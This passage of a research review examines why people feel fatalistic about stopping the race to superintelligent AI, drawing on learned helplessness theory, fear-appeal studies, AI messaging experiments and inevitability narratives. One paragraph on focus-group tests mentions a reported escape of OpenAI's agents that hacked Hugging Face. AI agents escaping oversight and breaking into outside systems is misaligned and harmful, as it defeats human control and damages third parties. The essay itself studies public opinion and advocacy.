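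"Learned Helplessness in Humans: Critique and Reformulation" (1978) distinguishes personal from universal helplessness. In personal helplessness, someone concludes "I cannot", like a student who studies endlessly, hires tutors, fails anyway and decides that he is stupid. In universal helplessness, the conclusion is "Nobody can", as with a father who tries everything to save a child with leukemia and comes to believe the disease is incurable. Only the student thinks less of himself, but both give up because they expect that nothing they do will help.

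Fatalism about AI is mostly what Abramson and colleagues called universal helplessness, in which a person believes that neither he nor "relevant others", meaning roughly his peers, can solve a problem. The reasons people give are that companies compete, that states compete and that the knowledge has spread, none of which is a personal failing. A citizen who thinks Trump and Xi could stop the race can still be universally helpless, because presidents are not his peers. A nurse or an accountant need not feel inadequate for lacking a president's powers, just as a schoolchild is not ashamed of failing at a problem that only professional mathematicians can solve.

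The scheme has no obvious place for someone who thinks "I cannot, but we could". This belief is common in politics, where one letter or vote rarely decides anything. A campaigner who holds it has low self-efficacy and high collective efficacy, and may be the most useful member of the group.

Besides the question of whose fault it is, Abramson and colleagues distinguished lasting causes from passing ones and general causes from specific ones. People who wondered why the 2023 open letter did not bring about a pause could have given any of these answers:

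| | Lasting cause | Passing cause |
|---|---|---|
| General | "Money always beats caution." | "The world had too much else to worry about that year." |
| Specific | "AI companies ignore open letters." | "GPT-4 wasn't frightening enough." |

Someone who blames a failed campaign on money should expect to fail again, in any year and for any cause. Someone who thinks it failed because GPT-4 wasn't frightening enough has a reason to try again when a more frightening model appears, and someone who thinks open letters were the wrong method has a reason to try another. The "change is impossible" argument in climate politics is similar to blaming money, because it attributes failure to politics or human nature.

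An earlier experiment complicates the claim that "nobody can" makes people as passive as "I cannot". In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, depressed people who had failed at unsolvable problems did much better on later anagrams if they blamed the difficulty of the problems rather than their own incompetence. That would suggest universal helplessness does little harm. Abramson and colleagues could answer that these people had blamed one particular set of problems, and that anagrams were a new task. If so, believing that nobody can halt AI should make a person passive about AI but not about other things.

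Abramson and colleagues wrote that a person can be helpless in their sense whether or not the belief is true, and in 1978 they thought the father was right about leukemia. They also described an experiment by Alloy and Abramson in which students judged how much control they had over a green light. Depressed students judged this accurately, but when the light came on often, the others thought they had control even when they had none.

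Their recommended treatments reflect this. When a goal is attainable, a therapist should teach the missing skills or correct the expectation of failure. When it isn't, the alternatives include helping the patient towards "acceptance and resignation". On this account, whether to encourage a fatalist or console him depends on whether a halt is possible, which psychology cannot settle.

### The theory turned around

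In 2016 Maier and Seligman wrote that their original theory, that animals learn to be passive, had been backwards. They now think that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged adversity, and that animals can learn that they have control, which stops the passivity.

The evidence came mainly from rats. Maier's group put them in small boxes with a wheel and shocked their tails. Some rats could stop the shocks by turning the wheel, and others received identical shocks that ended only when a partner turned its own wheel. As Baratta and colleagues describe it, prolonged shock strongly activates the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of brainstem cells that releases serotonin, and this produces the passivity and fear. If the rat has control, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those cells.

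Researchers then silenced that part of the cortex in rats that could stop the shocks. These rats turned the wheel as well as before but were helpless afterwards. When the researchers activated it in rats with no control over the shocks, those rats later escaped normally. Activity in this region, which registers control, protected the rats whether or not they could actually stop the shocks.

This also explains why helplessness usually fades in two or three days in animals that have not been tested again, even though a learned lesson that nothing works should last. The brainstem cells stay oversensitive for about that long. The protection that comes from having had control lasts much longer. Rats that could stop shocks at 35 days old were still protected 56 days later, as adults. The protection also extended to other kinds of stress, including defeat by another rat in a different room on a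 different floor.

This may not apply to people, let alone to politics. Control gave female rats no such protection, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel as a habit, which uses a different brain circuit. Baratta and colleagues call their own extension of the findings to human therapy speculative. The commentary *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* argued that there was still not enough evidence for the reversal.

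If the reversal is right, recovery requires an experience of having made a difference, and forgetting past failures is not enough. An early study, *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (Seligman, Maier and Geer, 1968), fits this well. It found that helpless dogs recovered after the experimenters repeatedly forced them to make the movement that ended the shock. Helping a resigned person win something, such as a meeting with a legislator or a vote against a local data center, might then do more than telling them that a halt is possible.

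Nobody knows whether a win of that size would carry over to beliefs about superpowers. A win at the town council could also lead a campaigner to overestimate the chances of a treaty, much as the protected dogs worked hardest at a panel that was not connected to anything.

If people under prolonged threat are passive by default, the reversal also means we have to explain why a few people campaign against the AI race, rather than why most do not. It would help to know what those few have had control over in the past. But the default applies to prolonged aversive events like repeated shocks, and reading about superintelligence is a very different experience.

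### Whether belief in success brings people out to protest

Laboratory studies of helplessness look at a single animal with a single lever, but a halt would need many people to act together. The most useful evidence on that is a review of protest research, *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008), which combined studies of why people join strikes, demonstrations and similar efforts. It looked at three predictors: a sense of injustice, identification with the group, and efficacy, which the studies measured with statements such as "I think that together we can change" the problem.

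Across 53 samples with 12,758 people, the correlation between efficacy and collective action was 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.39. This is medium-sized by the usual conventions, and efficacy accounts for about 12% of the variation between people in collective action. The correlations for injustice and identity were similar, at 0.35 and 0.38.

Belief in success probably causes some of the action and doesn't merely accompany it. Studies that could support a causal conclusion, because they manipulated efficacy or followed people over time, found the same average correlation as the rest, 0.36. But the relationship weakens in conditions that resemble the AI debate:

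- For what van Zomeren and colleagues call incidental disadvantages, which arise from a particular issue or event, the correlation was 0.39. For structural ones, embedded in how society works, it was 0.25.
- It was 0.49 in experiments and 0.31 elsewhere.
- For all three predictors, correlations were lower for what people had actually done, between 0.21 and 0.30, than for what they intended to do, 0.36 or 0.37.
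- Among political groups, a category that included members of peace movements, it was 0.31.

Van Zomeren and colleagues illustrate incidental disadvantage with a neighbourhood that discovers plans for a wind farm there. A proposed data center is a similar case. Competition between companies and great powers looks more structural, so raising people's hopes of stopping it may move fewer of them to act than raising their hopes of stopping a data center.

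These numbers are also evidence against the simple formula for the gain from acting. If people took part only when they expected to make a difference, efficacy should be a much stronger predictor than the others. In the 27 samples that measured all three, injustice and efficacy had equal weights of 0.28 when analysed together, and identity added a direct effect of 0.21. People also protest because they are angry or because their friends are going. A fatalist might protest out of anger, and a hopeful person might stay at home because they don't identify with the cause. Identity is a particular difficulty for opponents of superintelligence because the group under threat is everyone, and few people think of themselves as members of humanity the way a nurse thinks of herself as a nurse.

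### Giving up on privacy

The closest precedent for resignation about a digital technology is online privacy. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow describe people who want to control the information companies have about them but feel unable to. They consider this digital resignation a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it.

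The idea grew out of a survey of Americans, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans resigned to giving up personal data, study finds*. More than half said that they did not want to lose control over their information but believed they already had. Turow, Hennessy and Draper concluded in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* that most people hand over data in return for discounts because they are resigned, although from the outside they seem to be accepting a bargain. Marketers had a more convenient explanation, that people think the trade is fair. Ignorance of how digital commerce works did not explain the behaviour either.

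The same confusion is possible with AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may approve of the race to superintelligence, or may dislike it but see no point in giving up a handy tool. A company cannot distinguish between the two by counting users. A survey has to cover both what people want and what they think they can get, as the privacy survey did.

People learn to feel powerless over their privacy through repeated experience, because every week websites demand that they agree to terms they cannot change. This is similar to pressing a panel that does nothing, as in the experiments on learned helplessness. But few people have ever tried to stop the race to superintelligence, so most who feel powerless over it did not learn this from failed attempts of their own.

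### Whether the term fits

The main objection to calling AI fatalism learned helplessness is that most people have never written to a politician about AI, let alone done so repeatedly without success. According to *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a review of the field, the condition follows prolonged exposure to uncontrollable stress and repeated unsuccessful attempts to cope with it. The people who signed the 2023 letter did try something and saw it fail, but that was one small failure, and the 1974 experiment with random rewards suggests that a small amount of failure may even make people try harder. The description fits a campaigner who has spent years on petitions and hearings much better.

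Two arguments might extend it to everyone else. The first is that helplessness could carry over from other causes. A person who marched against a war, gave up plastic bags and watched emissions rise may have concluded that ordinary people never get their way, and assume the same about AI without trying to influence it. Abramson and colleagues expected this kind of general and lasting explanation to spread, and the transfer from noise to anagrams shows that some spreading happens. But those experiments tested people soon after the failure, not years later.

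The other argument is that people can pick up the expectation of failure from others. In the 1978 theory, the belief that nothing will work produces the passivity, and experience matters because it produces the belief. Hiroto's guessing-game instructions slowed students down whether or not their button had worked earlier. If hearsay can do the same for a political cause, many people could behave as though they had failed at something they never attempted. They would have adopted the belief because someone told them, rather than learned it from experience. For most of the public, then, learned helplessness is an analogy, and low efficacy is the more accurate term.

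Recent polling on AI and control does not show whether people feel helpless to halt the race to superintelligent AI, because wanting control is different from believing one has none. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reported that 86% of business owners and executives thought full ownership and control of the AI they use should be a priority. Voters were more worried about AI disrupting the economy than about it escaping human control, and 57% of workers in an August 2025 survey saw new technology as more of an opportunity than a threat. People could hold either of these views whether or not they felt helpless about a halt.

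A better survey would ask for the two probabilities in the definition of control. It would ask how likely a halt is if people like the respondent campaign for one, and how likely it is if they don't. Respondents who give two low but different answers are pessimistic, while those who give the same answer to both, whether high or low, are fatalistic. The survey should repeat the questions for the respondent alone, for a large movement and for governments, and ask what the respondent has tried before and why it failed.

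To find out whether failure causes the passivity, researchers would need something like the original three groups. One group of volunteers would campaign on a minor local issue where harder work brings visible results, a second would campaign but get the same results whatever they did, and a third would not campaign. A week later, someone apparently unconnected with the study would offer all of them a real chance to act on AI, and the researchers would count who took it. If learned helplessness causes the passivity, the volunteers whose effort made no difference should do less than those who never campaigned. If Maier and Seligman's revised theory extends to politics, those who saw their work pay off should do the most. If all three groups are equally inactive, their passivity about AI has another cause.

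Such a study should also include good news. The dogs that jumped the barrier and then went back to enduring the shock had not noticed that jumping worked. A helpless person should likewise learn little from a success, such as a company stopping a training run under public pressure, whereas a reasoned pessimist should raise their estimate of the chance of halting the race at least slightly. The researchers would have to choose the success carefully, since a pessimist may have good reasons to think that a single company's pause changes nothing.

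## Why warnings without a remedy can produce withdrawal

Many people have come across a warning that AI might kill everyone, but few have tried to stop the race to superintelligence. Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly to find ways to persuade people to look after their teeth, stop smoking or get vaccinated. Some concluded that a warning can make people less likely to act unless it also gives them something useful to do.

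### First the threat, then the remedy

In 1965 Leventhal, Singer and Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Some students also received a map of the campus with the health centre marked on it, and a request to work out when they could go there for a shot. The more frightening booklets made students keener on vaccination but no more likely to get vaccinated. About 28% of the students with the map went for a shot, compared with about 3% of those without it. Students who received the map but no warning didn't go.

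In 1975, Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory, in which people's motive to protect themselves depends on three beliefs: how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and whether the recommended response would prevent it. These correspond to L, p and d in the formula for the gain from acting. Rogers multiplied the three, so if any of them is zero, a person has no motive to act. He later added people's confidence that they can carry out the response and the drawbacks of doing so, and he dropped the strict multiplication because experiments did not support it.

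If belief in the danger and belief in a remedy simply multiply, telling a fatalist that the danger is even greater than he thought has no effect. In 1992 Kim Witte predicted that it could do harm. In her extended parallel process model, people first judge whether a threat is serious and whether it could happen to them. They ignore the rest of the message unless they think both are true, in which case they become frightened and judge whether the remedy works and whether they could carry it out. People who are satisfied with the remedy act to control the danger. The others try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that somebody is manipulating them. Witte thought people switch to controlling their fear when the threat seems too great for the remedy, so extra fear might even stop someone who had been acting.

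The same warning can therefore turn one reader into a denier and another into a fatalist. Suppose two colleagues, a man and a woman, read an article about extinction from AI that proposes no remedy. He decides that the experts are drumming up investment, which lowers p, and he feels better. She believes every word but concludes that nobody can do anything, which lowers d, and she also feels better because nobody can blame her for failing to do the impossible. Witte's list of defensive reactions doesn't include fatalism, but in a 1987 study of how women coped with information about breast cancer, Rippetoe and Rogers counted fatalism and hopelessness as bad ways of coping, alongside avoidance and wishful thinking.

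The model doesn't predict whether a particular person will turn to denial or fatalism, though their earlier beliefs probably matter. Someone who already distrusts technology companies can easily dismiss the danger as marketing, while an engineer who sees AI systems improve every month may find fatalism easier than denial. Some people also become pessimistic without being afraid. For example, someone who has studied arms control may calmly conclude that a treaty would fail.

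### Less effective, or worse than nothing

Researchers broadly agree that fear works better with a remedy, but they disagree about whether fear without one does harm. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals*, combined about a hundred studies and found that strong fear changed behaviour most when the remedy was convincing and produced the most defensive reactions when it was not. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, found only six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In those six, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and the effect was 0.31 standard deviations.

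A much larger review, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. It covered 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. Messages that included a statement about efficacy produced a gain of 0.43, and those without one still produced a gain of 0.21.

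These results conflict less than they seem to. An average gain of 0.21 is possible even if some people withdraw, as long as more people respond to the warning. Tannenbaum and colleagues also counted attitudes and intentions, not just behaviour. In the tetanus experiment, extra fear improved attitudes and intentions but had no effect on vaccinations.

The bigger problem with applying this research to AI is that most of it is about health. A smoker who reads a warning without advice already knows that the remedy is to stop smoking. Someone who reads a warning about superintelligence usually has no remedy in mind, and may have heard many times that none exists. The gain from warnings without a remedy may depend on people already knowing one, in which case it would not carry over to AI.

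### Experiments on AI warnings

The ideal experiment would test the same extinction warning with and without a believable way to stop the race. The main experiments on AI messages have varied other things, such as tone or topic.

A master's student came fairly close to testing whether warnings without a remedy cause withdrawal, in a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans. Three randomly chosen groups each read a different article about catastrophic risk from AI, and a control group read none. One article covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from the dangers to the efforts.

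The article on the dangers alone raised the perceived risk most, with 9% of its readers rating the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the most support for a six-month pause on some AI development, though it should have produced the least if fear without a remedy made people withdraw. All three articles increased support for regulation. The hopeful one did so slightly more than the others, though the difference could be due to chance, and its readers were more inclined to think that regulation would work.

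Readers who felt more hopeful were less likely to support the pause. That makes sense if they hoped that researchers already had the problem under control, which is close to cheerful fatalism. Hope that a campaign for a pause would succeed might have had the opposite effect. By asking about a pause, the student also gave the frightened readers a remedy they could support without any effort. The fearful and hopeful articles both made people slightly more willing to read and talk about the risks. The student used only one article for each tone and tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, so some of these differences may come from the wording or from chance.

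*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 test of 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

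Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect an AI takeover with anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred this from research in other fields and did not test it. Low efficacy is another possible explanation, because it is easier to imagine a law protecting children from chatbots than one preventing extinction. But jobs was the strongest theme, which doesn't fit this explanation well, because people in focus groups who worried about their jobs seldom connected the worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

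Their method could not have detected a backfire. A forced ranking always puts some theme last, and without a group that saw no message, there is no way to tell whether the extinction messages discouraged people or encouraged them less than the others did. Each theme also had only three messages, so one message could heavily affect its score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real.

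Extinction also came last in a British trial, but job losses did less well there. The research group Social Change Lab ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 adults, according to the blog post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026). On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. That might help explain the order, since it is easier to be angry with a company that wants to build a data center nearby than with a race involving several companies and two governments.

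The post contrasts PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is a little unfair, because signing a petition takes much less time than marching. The petitioners also had a much more achievable goal, so the contrast may have as much to do with efficacy as with the topic.

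Battiston, Boffa and colleagues studied messages about automation and jobs, rather than extinction, in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). In the autumn of 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A control group read nothing, and the rest read one of three statements by a fictional politician. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI, the pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. Everyone could then choose one of three matching petitions on Change.org, or none. The table gives the differences from the control group in percentage points.

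| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but the pessimistic statement did not significantly reduce it. That would fit Witte's model, since the statement offered a remedy along with the threat. But the balanced statement also promised to protect workers, and people who read it became less willing to sign. Perhaps they were less sure what to ask for after reading that the future was uncertain. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again a couple of months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

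Real incidents may persuade people whom expert warnings do not. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second described the escape of OpenAI's agents, which had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of this, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

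The scripts also proposed remedies, including government testing, a "kill switch" and tighter export controls on chips. In the first round, participants supported these remedies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, but some doubted the remedies would work. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of those men favoured a binding international agreement, so their doubts about one remedy led them to want a stronger one rather than give up. The groups were not a controlled experiment, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not fully explain the change between rounds.

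People do not always respond to talk of extinction by denying it. After a talk and discussion at Harvard, the median attendee's estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and the survey did not measure whether any of them took action afterwards.

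### Doom and hope in climate campaigns

Climate change is the closest comparison, because it is also a global danger that nobody can stop alone. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans in a single experiment, which allowed direct comparison. The most consistently effective message gave examples of campaigns that had worked, such as the Sunrise Movement's push for climate policies in the Inflation Reduction Act, and told people that taking part would make them happier and connect them with others. It increased public advocacy, such as sharing a video or promising to attend a march, by 10 percentage points, and political advocacy by 6. Follow-up work suggested that belief in efficacy accounted for most of the effect, but that appeals to efficacy or positive emotion alone worked less well than the two combined.

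A message that combined frightening forecasts with possible solutions did less well than the story of a campaign that won. This seems to count against simply adding a remedy to a warning, but the two messages differed in how clearly they showed that action can work, as well as in tone. The frightening one described rising seas, droughts and heat waves, followed by only a question about whether climate action would make the world fairer.

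No single message worked best for every action. A patriotic appeal was the most effective at getting people to write letters to their representatives, which the researchers delivered. An appeal to keep America's natural treasures pure raised the most money for an environmental group.

A field test by Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, seems to favour alarm. Shreedhar, one of the researchers, explained in LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* that people said they wanted gentle, polite messages. But in the test, on 350,000 people, urgent messages about floods near their homes worked better, and telling people to act worked better than asking them to. This contradicts the advice to lead with hope, but it conflicts much less with Witte's model, because Shreedhar recommends that campaigners show people why the issue matters and then "tell them what to do".

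Some of the disagreement over doom messages comes from measuring different outcomes. In an earlier global experiment that Goldwert and colleagues describe, messages that provoked negative emotions increased sharing of climate information on social media the most, while writing a letter to a future generation increased policy support the most. None of the interventions increased tree planting, which took real effort. Alarming messages may spread well online without getting many people to do anything harder than share them.

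Sometimes an emotional message has no detectable effect. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reported an experiment with 1,654 people in which parents received a letter from either an imagined future person or their own child in the future. Neither letter did more than a factual report to increase support for climate policy or willingness to donate.

The most successful climate message is also hard to adapt to AI. Climate campaigners can name laws they helped pass, but campaigners against superintelligence have not yet won anything comparable to a halt. They would have to cite smaller victories or examples from other movements, and readers may reasonably doubt that those apply.

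### Saying yes and signing

Nearly 43% of the people in Battiston and colleagues' survey said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Some of the gap arose because the polling company did not allow a link to the petition until the end of the survey. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) avoided this problem by putting a real petition in a pop-up window, where participants entered their names and email addresses. In Social Change Lab's trial, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition. Since signing rates vary this much between studies, they may depend on the petition and how easy it is to sign, as well as on how strongly people feel.

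Promises are even less reliable when the action is hard. Among participants in the climate megastudy who received no message, 65% committed to attending a climate march, but only 19% reported signing a petition and 16% shared a video. Marching takes far more effort than either, so most of the people who committed to march probably did not do it.

A fatalist can also sincerely support a pause on AI. A frightening article could in principle make readers both more supportive of a pause and more resigned to not getting one, and researchers who surveyed them only about their support would count the article as a success. To detect withdrawal, researchers would have to check weeks later what people have done and whether they now avoid the subject.

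Lasting withdrawal is hard to measure, because people who avoid a subject are probably the least likely to answer a second survey about it. When Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks, only 25% responded, too few to show whether the effects had lasted.

### Whether a hopeful warning is honest

Campaigners who believe that extinction is likely would be misleading the public if they responded to this research by playing down extinction, talking about jobs and staying cheerful. They would also be managing the public rather than informing it. This approach might not work either, since the most frightening article in the experiment with 1,200 Americans produced the most support for a pause.

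Campaigners can offer a remedy without understating the danger. A doctor can tell a patient that a tumour will probably kill him without treatment and that surgery might save him. Similarly, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts extinction on the present course but argues that governments could still prevent it. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises moving away from stories of inevitable harm, and campaigners can do that while still saying the harm is very likely.

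Warning people about extinction doesn't have to distract them from AI's present harms. Neuroscience News describes three experiments, with 10,800 people, that tested whether stories about extinction have this effect. According to the summary in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

Campaigners also have to be honest about the remedy. A campaigner who privately gives a treaty one chance in twenty should not tell people it is within reach. She could say that the chance is small and, if she has reason to think so, that a large campaign might double it. This message is less inspiring, and none of these experiments tested how people respond to a remedy that will probably fail.

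People can also believe in a remedy that is too weak. In the 1950s, smokers who were afraid of cancer could switch to filtered cigarettes, which felt like a precaution but did little to protect them. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to testing and audits that also reduce catastrophic risks, but they admit that the campaigns might get no further than measures like parental controls for chatbots, which might "pacify public concern". If nothing short of a halt would prevent the catastrophe, people reassured by parental controls would be in as much danger as people who never believed the warning.

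## How calling AI inevitable makes people accept it

Most people who think nobody can stop the race to superintelligence got the idea from someone else. Company heads, senators and even campaigners often talk about advanced AI as something that is going to happen. An inevitability narrative presents a technology's arrival as certain and as nobody's choice. People who believe such a narrative will put d, the difference that acting makes, close to zero. Psychologists have found that people tend to dislike an unwelcome event less once they think it is sure to happen, so someone who keeps hearing that superintelligence is inevitable might also eventually stop wanting a halt.

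### Technological determinism and its critics

Technological determinism is the idea that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt to it. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a version of it in "Do Machines Make History?" (1967). He observed that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, that inventions seldom leap far ahead of existing knowledge, and that experts can foresee many of them. This suggested to him that technologies develop in a fairly fixed order, in which no society could reach nuclear power before mastering electricity.

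Even if technologies develop in a fixed order, as Heilbroner argued, nobody has to take the next step. He also thought technological determinism was mainly a problem of one historical period, when capitalism had set technical change loose but the institutions for controlling it were still rudimentary. If so, better institutions would make determinism less true.

The historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx distinguished hard from soft determinism in *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994). Hard determinists think technology itself causes change, while soft determinists think it exerts strong pressure, but only through people with economic, political and cultural motives. Few people are hard determinists about AI. Those who call AI unstoppable usually mean that competition will keep engineers working on it, which is a soft determinist claim and could be true.

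Most scholars who study technology and society had rejected technological determinism by 2008, when Sally Wyatt published "Technological Determinism Is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism". Wyatt argued that they should still take it seriously because so many other people believed it or found it useful. For example, managers can defend redundancies by saying that new machines left them no alternative. Wyatt called this justificatory determinism, and managers can use it without believing it.

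*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) retells an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester. It suited large farms that could afford it, and the industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. When an organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending tax money on a machine that benefited a few private interests, many people dismissed the critics as opponents of progress. Yet officials at a public university had chosen to fund the harvester and could have funded something else.

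Winner wrote that people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, and that once they have invested in equipment and formed habits, "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes". On this view, a technology that nobody had to build can become very hard to stop, and each new data center would make the claim that AI is inevitable a little truer.

### Leaving out the people who choose

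Leach mainly studies six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach picked out passages of one to six lines from 15 hours of testimony and sorted them by theme. Industry witnesses repeatedly expressed three beliefs, which senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

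William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the AI genie was out of the bottle, because the algorithms were public and anyone could send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers. Two of the three witnesses at that hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 open letter asking for a pause. Russell put the money to be made from human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more and called it a magnet.

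| Speaker | Words | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dally | "The AI genie is already out of the bottle" | Companies that design and sell the chips, including his own |
| Russell | "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward" | Investors and founders who want the money |
| Blumenthal | "We right now have a gold rush" | Legislators who could send in the law enforcers |

Leach concludes that the belief in inevitability kept Blumenthal from considering laws to slow AI down, even though he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. This goes somewhat further than the evidence, because Leach gives representative quotations but doesn't count how often each belief came up, and senators may have held the belief before the hearings. Booker talked about the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Blumenthal was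 also right that the pause wouldn't happen. And talk of inevitability didn't rule out every constraint, since Sam Altman of OpenAI asked at the first hearing for a federal agency to license the most capable models.

Leach also notices that industry witnesses described AI both as unstoppable and as so fragile that heavy regulation would stall it. They could reconcile these claims by saying that AI will advance somewhere whatever Congress does, but America could easily lose its lead. That would mean Congress can stop American companies, and the argument against doing so rests on foreign competition rather than inevitability.

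The heads of AI companies have written about the future in a similar way. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) closely read two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, then describes a "path to the Intelligence Age", as though the destination had been there all along. He sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked". Barkett objects that this leaves out the firms that bet on the method and everyone who paid for it. Both essays concede that AI has risks, but neither mentions competitors or what the companies owe their investors.

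Barkett concludes that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both present artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, as historically inevitable. This is a better description of Altman, though even he wrote that the path is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", and people can withhold their will. Amodei comes closest to using the word "inevitable" when he writes about democracy and the rule of law. He thinks humanity was already heading towards them, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could help it get there faster. In 2026 both men called for slower AI development, so their earlier writing did not stop them from treating the pace of AI as something people can choose.

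Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this way of writing to the Singularitarians, who expect technological progress to accelerate until it transforms humanity beyond recognition. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued that people could be surer of this outcome than of the technical route to it. Ten years later he added that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first, because there was so much to gain from them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further and called the transformation "destiny", the continuation of a growth in order that began with the Big Bang. Altman's 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything" also describes the future as "unstoppable", though without tracing it to the Big Bang.

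### Determinism among those who warn

Enthusiasts are not the only people who write about AI as though its course were fixed. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three texts:

- *The Problem*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) predicts extinction.
- "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which the investor Marc Andreessen predicts abundance.
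- The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is concerned with the harm AI already does to marginalised people.

They asked whether each text presents AI's development as inevitable or leaves room for human choice, and found determinism in all three. MIRI expects catastrophe, Andreessen expects markets and technology to bring prosperity, and DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequalities.

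But none of the three is a fatalist, because all three predictions depend on what people do. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments halt development, and DAIR expects entrenched inequality unless communities resist and developers refuse to build harmful systems. Both warnings give people a reason to act. Andreessen calls his critics "Luddites" and "communists", which would be pointless if nobody could slow technology down.

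Oldenburg and Papyshev make a stronger point when they say that MIRI presents a global "off switch" as the only workable remedy. A reader who accepts the rest of MIRI's argument but thinks governments will never agree to an off switch has to conclude that nobody can prevent the catastrophe.

Bareis and Katzenbach read policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany for a 2022 study cited by Oldenburg and Papyshev. The four countries had different economic and political visions, but all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive.

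These are all studies of texts. Barkett acknowledges that close reading can't show whether readers are persuaded, and the same is true of the other studies. Testing how people are affected by hearing that an outcome is certain requires experiments, and the relevant ones are about elections, tuition fees and traffic laws.

### Warming to what seems likely

In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) tested whether people find fault with a welcome political event that seems unlikely, and find something to like in an unwelcome one that seems likely, before either happens. Earlier surveys had shown that people rate likely events as more desirable, but that could have been wishful thinking, in which people expect what they want. Kay and colleagues therefore changed how likely an event seemed and then measured how much people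 wanted it.

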